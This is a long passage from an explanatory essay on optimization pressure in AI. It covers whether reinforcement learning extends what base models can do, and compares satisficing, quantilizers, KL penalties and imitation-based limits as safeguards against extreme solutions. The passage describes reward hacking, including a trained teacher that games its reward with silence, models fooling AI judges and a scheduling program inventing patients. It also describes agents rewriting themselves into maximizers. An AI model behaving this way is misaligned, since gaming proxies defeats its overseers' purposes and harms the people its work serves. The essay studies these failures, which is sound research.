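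Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models could solve. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one valid line of reasoning. A model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model also beat the base model at every k. The new data extended the range of problems the model could solve, while reinforcement learning had not, as one would expect if Millidge's account is right.

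RLVR might stay close to the base model because training can reward only the answers the model samples. If the right answer has a probability of one in a billion and the model makes eight attempts per problem, the model will almost never produce it during training. Taking only a few samples protects an agent from rare harmful plans, and it also keeps training from finding those plans, at least at the start.

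Later work has supported part of this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, although longer training produced a modest real gain in reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed which answers a model gave, but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end.

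Zhang and colleagues tried to find where the gain from RLVR came from. Their base model solved 10.0% of 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, on a single attempt, and the RLVR version solved 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of positions and raised the score to 18.4%. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, was enough alone to raise its score from 10.0% to 13.2%.

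Most of the words could come from the base model, but a few decisions had to come from the trained one. Zhang and colleagues tried exaggerating the base model's own preferences by raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power, so that an answer twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. This helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on the AIME. "Sharpening" is therefore too simple a description of what RLVR does, even in a case where the trained model stays close to the original.

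Other researchers argue that a falling pass@256 hides real gains. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a standard method lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that were new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the losses to more training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more practice on that problem can't improve pass@256 and can only make the model's answers less varied. In the paper's experiments, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

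Chen and colleagues therefore concentrated training on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts. There were no correct answers to reward, so training made the failed answers less likely, which left more probability for others. Pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from 53.3% for the base model to 63.3%, while a standard method lowered it to 46.7%. The 2025 AIME has only 30 problems, so the improvement amounts to three. Later versions of the model could also solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. The base model might have solved some of these with more attempts, because a model with a one-in-1,000 chance per attempt fails 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

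*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest gain. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen solutions in it. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters never succeeded in 128 attempts per puzzle. Ordinary RLVR didn't improve the model, because every attempt earned zero reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. Once this had produced a few complete solutions, they switched to rewarding only those. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply until the model could solve the whole family.

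At the default of 768 programs per step, those 450 steps amount to about 350,000 attempts. The trained model can now write a solution straight away, but finding it took a search during training. In a separate set of tasks on simulating bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but mostly failed when a problem needed an unconventional approach.

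Most of these experiments used small models and short training runs, so they can't settle what the largest systems learn. They do show that training with an all-or-nothing reward mostly finds solutions the base model would already have found in a few hundred attempts, while partial credit lets training progress gradually to solutions that were far out of reach at the start. This weakens the hope that amortized systems avoid extremes, because many proxies give partial credit. For example, a score for patients seen or revenue earned rises with every small step towards the extreme.

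### New mathematics as a test

A proof that nobody has found can't be in the training data, so research mathematics is a stricter test of Millidge's prediction than competition problems are. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems. By late November they had made much more.

The obvious method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n^3 operations. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a faster method in October 2026, which outside researchers have since re-proved. On November 24 the company released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so no method can do better than about n^2.25. The November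 paper includes a formalization of the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

Millidge expected a language model asked for future knowledge to return plausible human speculation. On this question, human speculation favoured 2, but an AI system proved a different answer, which many experts did not expect. His forecast was therefore wrong about what AI built on language models could do. His reasoning might still hold for a model that only predicts text, but the leading systems of 2026 also learn from rewards and reason at length.

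The result fits Byrnes's dilemma less well. It counts against his expectation that such systems would stay close to human data. But a system can search hard for a proof without having any goals outside mathematics, so reaching new results doesn't by itself show that the system has become ruthless.

People who think trained systems stay near familiar behaviour can still point out that a computer can check a proof. Developers can therefore let a system make an enormous number of attempts and keep the ones that work, which they can't do for advice to a government or a plan to reform a school. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In open-ended work, a system may still have little to go on except what people have done before.

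This protects less than it might appear to, because the argument from extreme solutions is about systems that have a score to maximize. A computer can count the clinic's patients as easily as it can check a proof, but it can't check whether the clinic is good. When developers train a system on an automatic score that leaves out something people care about, the system can make repeated attempts, as it can in mathematics, but a high score doesn't guarantee success.

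## The reply that a limited search can still end at an extreme

The calculations that support the objection assume that an agent draws a few plans from a distribution in which harmful ones are rare. Critics of the objection think capable agents find good options differently. A search can skip nearly every option and still end at the best one, and the few plans an agent considers may already have been filtered. An agent that settles for "good enough" may therefore settle for an extreme option, and a more capable agent can reach more such options.

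### Finding the best option without examining most of them

Suppose the clinic's director has 50 workers, 50 jobs, and a table of how many hours each worker would take over each job. She wants to give each worker one job so that the total hours are as low as possible. The first worker can have any of 50 jobs, the next any of the remaining 49, and so on, which makes about 3 × 10^64 possible assignments. A computer that checked a trillion of them every second would need about 10^45 years to check them all.

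The Hungarian algorithm finds the exact best assignment in a number of steps of the order of 50^3, or 125,000. Three workers and three jobs are enough to show how it works. The table gives the hours:

| | Cleaning | Filing | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Cara | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Every assignment uses exactly one number from each row and one from each column, so subtracting 1 from all of Ann's numbers lowers every total by 1, and the best assignment stays the best. The algorithm subtracts the smallest number in each row (1 for Ann, 1 for Ben and 2 for Cara), then 1 from the cleaning column. This takes 5 hours off every assignment and leaves no negative numbers, so every assignment must take at least 5 hours.

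An assignment of exactly 5 hours would need three zeros in different rows and columns. But Ann and Ben each have only one zero, and both are under filing. So the algorithm subtracts another 1 from each of their rows and adds 1 back to the filing column, which leaves:

| | Cleaning | Filing | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Cara | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm has now taken 6 hours off every assignment. If Ann does the filing, Ben the cleaning and Cara the phones, all three remaining numbers are zero, so this assignment takes exactly 6 hours and no other can take less. The algorithm found it without adding up the hours for the other five assignments.

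If the director instead drew 125,000 assignments at random for her 50 workers, her chance of including the best one would be about 4 in 10^60. So the number of options an agent examines is a poor predictor of how close it gets to the argmax. The clinic's original scheduling program had infinitely many ways to divide 100 hours, but it only had to compare four corners because its objective was linear.

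Other problems have structure that a computer can use in a similar way. To find the shortest route between two towns, a program doesn't have to list every route, because the shortest route through a junction must begin with the shortest route to that junction. By contrast, no known method for finding the shortest round trip through a list of towns is sure to stay fast as the list grows. With 50 towns there are about 3 × 10^62 round trips, only a hundredth of the number of assignments, so the number of options alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

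Problems like assignment belong to a class called P, which means a computer can solve them in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For problems in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly but may not be able to find one as quickly. The round-trip problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as anything in NP. Most researchers suspect that P and NP differ, as The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) reports, but nobody has published a proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, discusses recent results on two of the institute's other prize problems but none on this one.

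A related result from November 2026 shows how much the number of steps in a calculation can depend on the problem's structure. The determinant and the permanent are two numbers computed from a square table. Both are sums with one term for every assignment of rows to columns, which for a 50-by-50 table means 3 × 10^64 terms. They differ only in that half the terms in the determinant have a minus sign. Those signs allow a shortcut that lets a computer find the determinant in about 50^3 steps. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models proved that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that if the permanent is calculated using additions and multiplications, the number of steps needed grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

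Defenders of the objection can answer that open-ended planning rarely has this structure. The Hungarian algorithm needs a complete table of 2,500 numbers and a total that is a simple sum. If some workers slow each other down when they work in neighbouring rooms, the total is no longer a simple sum and the problem becomes NP-hard. Someone planning to reform a school has no such table. The algorithm also chooses only among assignments. It can't falsify the hours or lock the director out of the building, so the extreme it finds lies within a narrow set of options that somebody defined in advance.

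The difficulty of finding an exact optimum is weaker protection, because an agent can do harm with a plan that is only close to the best. In the clinic, a schedule that scores 95% of the maximum treats 190 patients, which takes 95 hours and leaves at most five for cleaning and record-keeping. Good programs get close to the optimum on many NP-hard problems and have found exact shortest round trips through tens of thousands of points. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances in computing already provide most of the practical benefits people would expect if P equalled NP. It also points out that a fast algorithm need not "do any searching at all", which is one reason it is hard to prove that no fast algorithm exists.

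### What selected the plans

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a different reply to Turner and Baker. He accepted that a realistic agent might compare two or three plans instead of all of them, but didn't think this alone made the agent safer. Those plans are presumably not random, so someone who wants to know whether the agent is safe has to ask how it came up with them.

Suppose an agent plans in two stages. A fast process drafts a million plans, scores them roughly and passes the best three to the agent, which studies them closely. If each draft has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, and harmful drafts score highest, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the three is harmful. If the three were chosen at random, the chance would be 3 in a million. In both cases, someone who watched only the second stage would see an agent weighing three plans. Training can do the same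 filtering before the agent starts work, as it did for the clinic's network when the director rewarded it for the number of patients seen.

Shah argued more broadly that a useful AI's plans have to be strongly selected for something, however the AI works inside, so designers need a reason to expect that the selection favoured good outcomes and not something slightly different. Turner and Baker had contrasted a boy who wants high ratings from his mother with "value-child", who wants to work hard. Shah asked why the mother wouldn't end up with "almost-value-child", who likes difficult work, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

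He made the same point about an AI that people train to make diamonds. The trainers might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI for producing it. Or they might reward it for thinking about how to make pretty, transparent rocks, and find much later that it is filling the universe with quartz. Such an AI wouldn't have to compare many plans to do harm, because the first plan it thought of would be to make quartz.

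Turner replied that an agent's values don't have to be perfect. People keep loving their mothers even though their feelings vary from hour to hour. He also argued that how an agent comes up with plans can't be separated from how it judges them. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans because each has spent years learning about the things they care about. An AI that had been rewarded for making diamonds would come up with plans about diamonds, while one that had been rewarded for high scores from a grading program would come up with plans such as studying the grader's code.

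Shah thought that even an AI that values diamonds would face a similar problem. It might discover a cheaper process that leaves some impurities in the diamonds. If it runs enormous numbers of factories, even a saving of 0.001% matters, so it has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its search for savings is then also a search for mistakes in its own idea of a diamond. Turner answered, as he had about value-child, that this AI would at least want to avoid such mistakes. By the end, much of their disagreement was about how hard training would be. Turner expected it to be easier to train an agent with suitable values of its own than one that aims at a grader's score, while Shah, in Turner's summary, expected both to be hard.

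Shah's reply refutes the claim that considering only three plans is safe in itself. It does not refute the claim about typical plans, but defenders of that claim need evidence about the process that produces the plans. They could get some by sampling an agent's first drafts and counting the harmful ones. This would reveal common kinds of harm, but they would need about a billion drafts for a good chance of seeing a plan that turns up once in a billion.

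### Problems with satisficing

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why an agent that stops at the first satisfactory plan might still go to extremes.

Some agents that look like satisficers are really maximizers. The enchanted broom can never score more than 1, but as long as nothing penalizes extra effort, it keeps trying to raise the probability that the cauldron is full. Yudkowsky imagines it building several helpers to keep refilling the cauldron, in case one breaks down. This raises the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

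One remedy is to penalize the broom for effort. If every action after the cauldron is full lowers its score by 0.001, no further action is worth taking, because even complete certainty would add only 0.001. But the designers would have to make sure the penalty covers everything the broom sets in motion, including its helpers' work. If they measure effort badly, they will add another flaw to the objective.

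Another remedy is to let the broom accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. The broom then has no reason to prefer flooding the workshop, but it could still do so, because a flood also fills the cauldron. Which plan it chooses depends on how it comes up with plans. Yudkowsky argues that a single maximizing stage anywhere in this process can produce an extreme result. His example is a part of the agent that suggests plans while trying to use as little disk space as possible. In the clinic, such a part might suggest a schedule that is short to write down, like 100 hours of treatment and nothing else. That schedule treats more than the 120 patients the director asked for, so the final check would approve it.

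A defender can say that a stray preference like this needn't favour harmful plans. The shortest plan for filling a cauldron may well be to fetch some water, and a plan to build helpers takes longer to write down. Yudkowsky's argument shows that an extreme plan can pass a satisficer's final check, but not how often one will.

A satisficer may also build a maximizer. If it needs help, a maximizing assistant would probably meet its standard, and it has no reason to insist on an assistant that knows when to stop. In 2011 Armstrong went further in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, arguing that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its target, which is to become a maximizer. If U is the score and E(U) its expected value, then in general

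E(U if the agent maximizes U) ≥ E(U if the agent satisfices U)

A satisficer can expect a higher score if it becomes a maximizer, because a maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected score, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. The exception is when other agents punish it for being a maximizer. Armstrong concluded that if reaching the target directly requires a complicated strategy and rewriting itself is simple, the agent will find it easier to rewrite itself and leave the strategy to the maximizer it becomes.

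A commenter gave the example of Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. The host tosses a coin. If Sally loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her standard. Her expected prize is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximizer, she would refuse the 9 and get 10, so her expected prize would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. She can meet her standard only by turning herself into a maximizer before the toss.

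The example depends on how Sally's standard works. If she judged whole strategies before the toss, she would plan to refuse the first offer, without having to rewrite herself. She could also keep her usual way of choosing whenever several strategies met her standard. And if her score stopped rising at 9 paperclips, the prizes of 9 and 10 would count the same, so both strategies would be worth 8.5 and she would gain nothing by becoming a maximizer.

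A cap on the score also rules out some strange gambles. One chance in 10^100 of winning 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of 10 paperclips, so an agent like Sally would be content with it. With the score capped at 9, the gamble is worth almost nothing. But Armstrong pointed out that an agent that maximizes a capped score is already a maximizer. Like the broom, it would keep trying to make success more certain.

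Some commenters thought that a satisficer with a good enough plan would have no reason to change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer may also meet its standard, in which case the agent is indifferent between changing and staying as it is. He later decided that this indifference was the more serious problem, because satisficing leaves an agent's behaviour largely undefined. Suppose an agent can meet its standard by pressing a button in the next minute to make one paperclip. It could just press the button, but it could also first turn the universe into cream cheese, or rewrite itself to pursue almost any other goal, provided the button still gets pressed.

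A real agent thinks of plans in some order, though. If pressing the button comes to mind first, Simon's kind of satisficer presses it and stops. This defence therefore works only if ordinary plans come to mind first, which depends on the base distribution, as the answer to Shah does.

Designers can also set standards for more than one thing. One commenter argued that an agent that has to do reasonably well on hundreds of things people care about would find it hard to neglect something closely connected with them. Armstrong replied that one can always merge several standards into one, by scoring each plan on the standard it meets by the smallest margin, so the agent is still a satisficer with the same weaknesses. But a plan that meets the merged standard still has to meet each of the original ones. If the director asks for 120 patients, 15 hours of cleaning and 10 of record-keeping, every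 acceptable schedule includes some cleaning, even if the program becomes a maximizer in order to meet the merged standard, though nothing protects the tasks she forgot to list.

### More capable agents have more options

Suppose the director requires 20 hours of cleaning and 15 of record-keeping, and tells the program to treat as many patients as it can in the remaining time. It schedules 65 hours of treatment and 130 patients a week, and everyone is happy with it for years. Then she lets it set the length of appointments. It cuts them from 30 minutes to five and schedules 780 patients a week, none of whom gets a proper examination. Later she gives it access to the patient database, where it can enter as many imaginary patients as it likes. The objective stayed the same throughout and the program always picked the best option available, so it behaved well only while it had no better way to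 raise its score.

Yudkowsky calls this the context change problem. An agent can also gain new options by getting better at thinking of them, without anyone giving it new powers. He argues that designers can't rule out the danger by imagining every strategy an advanced agent might use, because the agent can consider more strategies than they can. He also expects early failures to be mild and easy to patch, which could persuade developers that they have solved a problem when they have only fixed its early symptoms.

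Even one new ability can make most of an option space unfamiliar. An agent with 10 possible commands has 10^20 plans of 20 steps. With an eleventh command, it has about 6.7 × 10^20, and 85% of those use the new command at least once. Nobody could have tested the plans that use it on the old agent. A defender can reply that an agent with settled habits might hardly ever use the new command, so the chance that it considers a harmful plan can stay about the same even when the option space grows a great deal.

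This reply is weaker if the amount of search grows too. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. Developers will pay for far more search than an agent needs for everyday decisions when an answer is valuable enough, so a safety argument based on five plans per decision doesn't cover such cases.

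Shah's reply to Turner helps the critics, but he is more optimistic on this point. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, a 2019 interview, he argued that if AI improves gradually, systems will probably fail in lesser ways before they fail in ways that could cause human extinction. Developers could then correct the systems while they are in use. He expected developers to learn from these failures instead of fixing only the surface problem, though he was fairly confident that several people would disagree.

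In the clinic, the five-minute appointments would be a warning. The director could respond by setting a minimum appointment length, which wouldn't stop the program from inventing patients later. Or she could conclude that the number of patients is a bad objective and replace it before giving the program access to the database. But if the program gained both abilities in the same week, it might start inventing patients without first shortening appointments, and she would get no warning.

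## The proposal to limit search on purpose

Designers could deliberately limit an agent's search and keep the limits in place as the agent improves, instead of counting on it to run out of time. The best-known proposal is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, described in 2015.

### How a quantilizer works

A quantilizer needs a base distribution that people trust, an objective, and a fraction q. It ranks the options by the objective, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks an option at random from that part.

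Suppose the clinic's director has 10,000 schedules written by experienced managers, and one of them gives all 100 hours to treatment and none to cleaning. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer ranks the schedules by patients seen, keeps the best 100 and picks one of those at random, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing the schedule with no cleaning. A maximizer would always choose that schedule, while a program that copied a manager's schedule at random would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer based on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

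The general guarantee takes two lines. Let p(a) be the probability of option a in the base distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The options it keeps have a total probability of q, and scaling that total up to 1 multiplies each of them by 1/q. Options below the cut get zero, and an option that straddles the cut gets whatever remains. So for every option

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

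Now let c(a) be the harm that option a does, which can be zero but not negative. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)·c(a)

The last sum is the expected harm of acting on the base distribution directly. If the base distribution leads to a catastrophe once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which options are harmful, and no matter how high the harmful ones score.

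Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected score under the same guarantee. If a method chose some option a with probability greater than p(a)/q, and all the harm lay in that option, the expected harm would exceed the limit. A designer who wants protection against every possible pattern of harm must therefore cap each option's probability at p(a)/q. The highest expected score under those caps comes from giving the best options their maximum probability, in order of score, until they make up a fraction q of the base distribution.

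This also partly answers Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer. As MIRI points out, a quantilizer avoids handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. If people hand a decision to a maximizer once in a million times, the quantilizer does it at most once in 10,000.

### Comparison with best-of-100

Best-of-n with n = 100 has the same worst case, since the np bound is 100 times one in a million. The two methods still differ slightly. Best-of-100 has a 37% chance of drawing nothing from the top 1% of the base distribution, and on average about 1% of the distribution scores higher than its choice, compared with 0.5% for the quantilizer.

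If the harmful options are the highest scorers, the quantilizer and best-of-100 each choose one about once in 10,000 decisions. If they are spread evenly through the top 1%, the quantilizer's risk stays the same and best-of-100's risk falls to about 63% of that. The quantilizer also moves further from the base distribution, by ln(100), or 4.6 nats, compared with 3.6 nats for best-of-100. Best-of-100 is therefore slightly milder, but the quantilizer gets better scores with the same worst-case risk.

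*Quantilizers and Generative Models* treats drawing several answers from a language model and keeping the best as the natural way to build a quantilizer, but questions whether the gain justifies the compute. A hundred draws take a hundred times as much compute as one and give at most 6.6 bits of selection, and each further bit doubles the compute. A developer could do more by using that compute for a bigger model. A quantilizer could conceivably be trained instead, but one participant in a discussion in the newsletter of the research group Forethought called that an open problem.

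### Where the guarantee runs out

The proposal depends on the base distribution. One could obtain this distribution by training a language model on human writing and asking it how a good person would do the task. But people who describe themselves as good sometimes aren't, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the possibility that the model would occasionally imitate a deceptive AI posing as a good person. A very accurate predictor of a particular person creates a different problem, because it may assign nearly all the probability to one action and leave the quantilizer with almost nothing to choose between.

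The guarantee is also weakest for the tasks where people most want help. Suppose only one plan in a billion from the base distribution would solve some problem in chemistry. A quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to find such a plan reliably. If the base risk of catastrophe is one in a million, the bound on the risk is then 1,000, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. *Recursive Quantilizers II* notes that the bound is c/q, where c is the base risk, so it fails once the target is rarer than catastrophe. Developers can make good plans more common by asking the model to imitate an extremely capable person, but capable people can also do more damage. Lowering q is an easy way to get more out of a system that falls short, but it also raises the bound on the risk.

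Ryan Carey found another gap in Taylor's guarantee. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits an action's real value into the explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit part that they left out. The guarantee needs an upper limit on the implicit part. Without one, large hidden benefits and large hidden harms can cancel out in the base distribution, so that it looks safe on average, while the top 1% contains only the harms. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either plain maximization or plain imitation gives the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee. According to the post, this last case fits a fully general autonomous agent, whose actions can have complicated effects far into the future.

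Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games, each with a flawed proxy for the true score. In one, the player controls a hopping figure, and the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. A system that maximized the proxy leaned forward and fell over. Maximizers did badly on the true score in all three games, and the quantilizers beat them each time. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game where Taylor's guarantee applied. The quantilizers were themselves trained approximations, so they may not have met the conditions of the theory exactly.

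Repeated use causes a subtler problem than risks adding up. Suppose managers skip cleaning on one day in ten, independently each day, and the schedules that skip it are the top tenth by patients seen. Skipping one day does no harm, but skipping 30 in a row, which managers would do with probability 10^-30, causes an outbreak. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that plans each day separately always picks from the top tenth, so it skips cleaning every day and the outbreak is certain, even though the quantilizer respects its limit on each single day.

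If it chose the whole month's plan at once, the probability of the outbreak would be at most 10^-29. But it would then have only one round of selection for all 30 days, which, if spread evenly, would discard only about the worst 7% of each day's schedules. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to sequences of decisions by assuming that the hidden costs at different steps are independent. The outbreak violates that assumption unless the model of the clinic includes how dirty the rooms are each day.

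The same thing happens if designers use one quantilizer's output as the base distribution for the next, a design that *Recursive Quantilizers II* considers. With a base risk of one in a million and q = 0.01, the bound rises to one in 10,000, then one in 100, then 1. The post suggests that each round might get better at recognizing catastrophes, which would lower the later risks, but gives no argument that the improvement would be fast enough.

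### The penalty on KL divergence

Developers of language models already use a relative of this idea. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual form of training on a learned score. Instead of maximizing the score r alone, the developers maximize

average of r(y) − β · D(π‖p)

where π is the model in training, p is a reference model (often the same model before this stage), D is the KL divergence, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference. The purpose is to stop the model from exploiting errors in r. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to p(y) · exp(r(y)/β). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference model towards high-reward answers, with a charge for any answer that the reference considered unlikely.

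*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of how the tilt can go wrong. A model has three possible outputs, with base probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy partly rewards a spurious feature, so the rare, bad output scores highest. Proxy scores of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64 would fit this description, and give:

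| | Good output | Middling output | Bad output | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

A strong penalty leaves the model better than it started, while a weak one allows the bad output to dominate. Nobody can choose the right β from the proxy scores, because that requires the values in the last column, which aren't available during training.

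The KL penalty protects less than a quantilizer because it limits an average over all outputs instead of capping each one. With a limit of one nat, a model can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to about 9.5%. A quantilizer the same distance from its base (q = 0.37) can raise it only to 2.7 in a million. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a KL penalty limits how far a model moves but not in which direction, so reward hacking (scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose) stays rare only if it is rare in the reference model and the permitted divergence is small. A high enough score can also outweigh the penalty for any amount of divergence, and the penalty can fail altogether when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are uncommon but not vanishingly rare.

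The penalty also never removes a bad output completely, because the tilted distribution gives some probability to everything the reference model might produce. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that once training has found the best trade-off between score and divergence, any further reduction in bad outputs lowers the penalized score.

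Recent experimental results for the penalty are discouraging. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model to score well with a weaker judge, then grading it with a stronger one. The default setup had no KL penalty, and the model hacked the weaker judge badly. Adding penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 left the hacking about the same. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes keeping the model where the proxy can be trusted, rather than near its old behaviour. The method steers training towards solutions where the objective changes little when the model's parameters change slightly, since the proxy tends to be more accurate there. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty when training on learned scores, and it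 also stopped models from fooling an AI judge in mathematics.

### Staying close to an imitation

Even a strict limit on divergence from a reference model has a weakness if that model only imitates the people designers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* how an agent can stay close to the imitation and still do things those people would never do.

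An ideal predictor gives some weight to every hypothesis that fits its data. Suppose the data are years of observations of a trusted person. One hypothesis is "this person behaves normally". Another is "this person behaves normally until some event E, then does whatever earns the most reward". If E has never happened, the two hypotheses fit the data equally well. The predictor gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, meaning those that a shorter program can express, and the second needs a somewhat longer program than the first. If its program is 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth as much weight.

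A person would never act on that one-in-a-million possibility, and sampling from the predictor would hardly ever produce it, but a reward-seeking agent can search for it. The agent waits for E, then switches to the reward-seeking behaviour. The switch adds about 20 bits of divergence, but only once, because from then on the predictor also predicts that the behaviour will continue. More data about the trusted person doesn't fix this. Over time the agent does run out of very simple events that have never happened before, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one left grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

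This need not contradict Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is probably safe, because their argument concerns a system that only imitates. Here, a second process searches the imitation for its least human possibilities.

The theory describes an ideal predictor that no computer could run, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model. They had a language model, Mixtral, write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, then trained the teacher to get positive-sounding replies. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune because either the teacher never learned anything or the penalty stopped restraining it once it found a high-reward strategy. So they capped the total KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

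With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. A silent student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and an empty exchange is so short that many fit into one conversation. The teacher used much of its allowance on the first few silences, after which the model assigned a higher probability to further silences, so each one used little more. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all of its allowance on the same strategy and partly succeeded. An AI judge preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat version about 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version about 89% of the time.

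Ten nats is a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. The agent was therefore probably further from real people than from the model of them. Making the conversations longer without raising the budget didn't make the silences less frequent, because the agent had already used the nats it needed to switch to silence. Silence is a harmless failure, but the experiment did not test whether seizing control of the reward would take as few nats.

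Their remedy relies on an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda designed in 2022. It keeps every reasonably plausible hypothesis about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one hypothesis is right and the person would never take a certain action, the imitator gives that action zero probability, and an agent limited to any finite KL divergence from the imitator can't take it. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator requests human help, which happens less and less often as it learns. Nobody knows how to build a practical version, and an agent that stays this close to people may lose some superhuman ability.

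### Stopping training before the proxy does harm

Designers can also limit optimization during training. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out why training on a proxy often helps before it harms, and derived a rule for when to stop training. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

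They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The achievable combinations form a solid with flat faces, like the clinic's possible schedules, and a reward is a direction through that solid. Training moves the policy towards higher proxy reward. While the policy is inside the solid, this also raises the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Once the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and the direction that still raises the proxy reward may lower the true reward.

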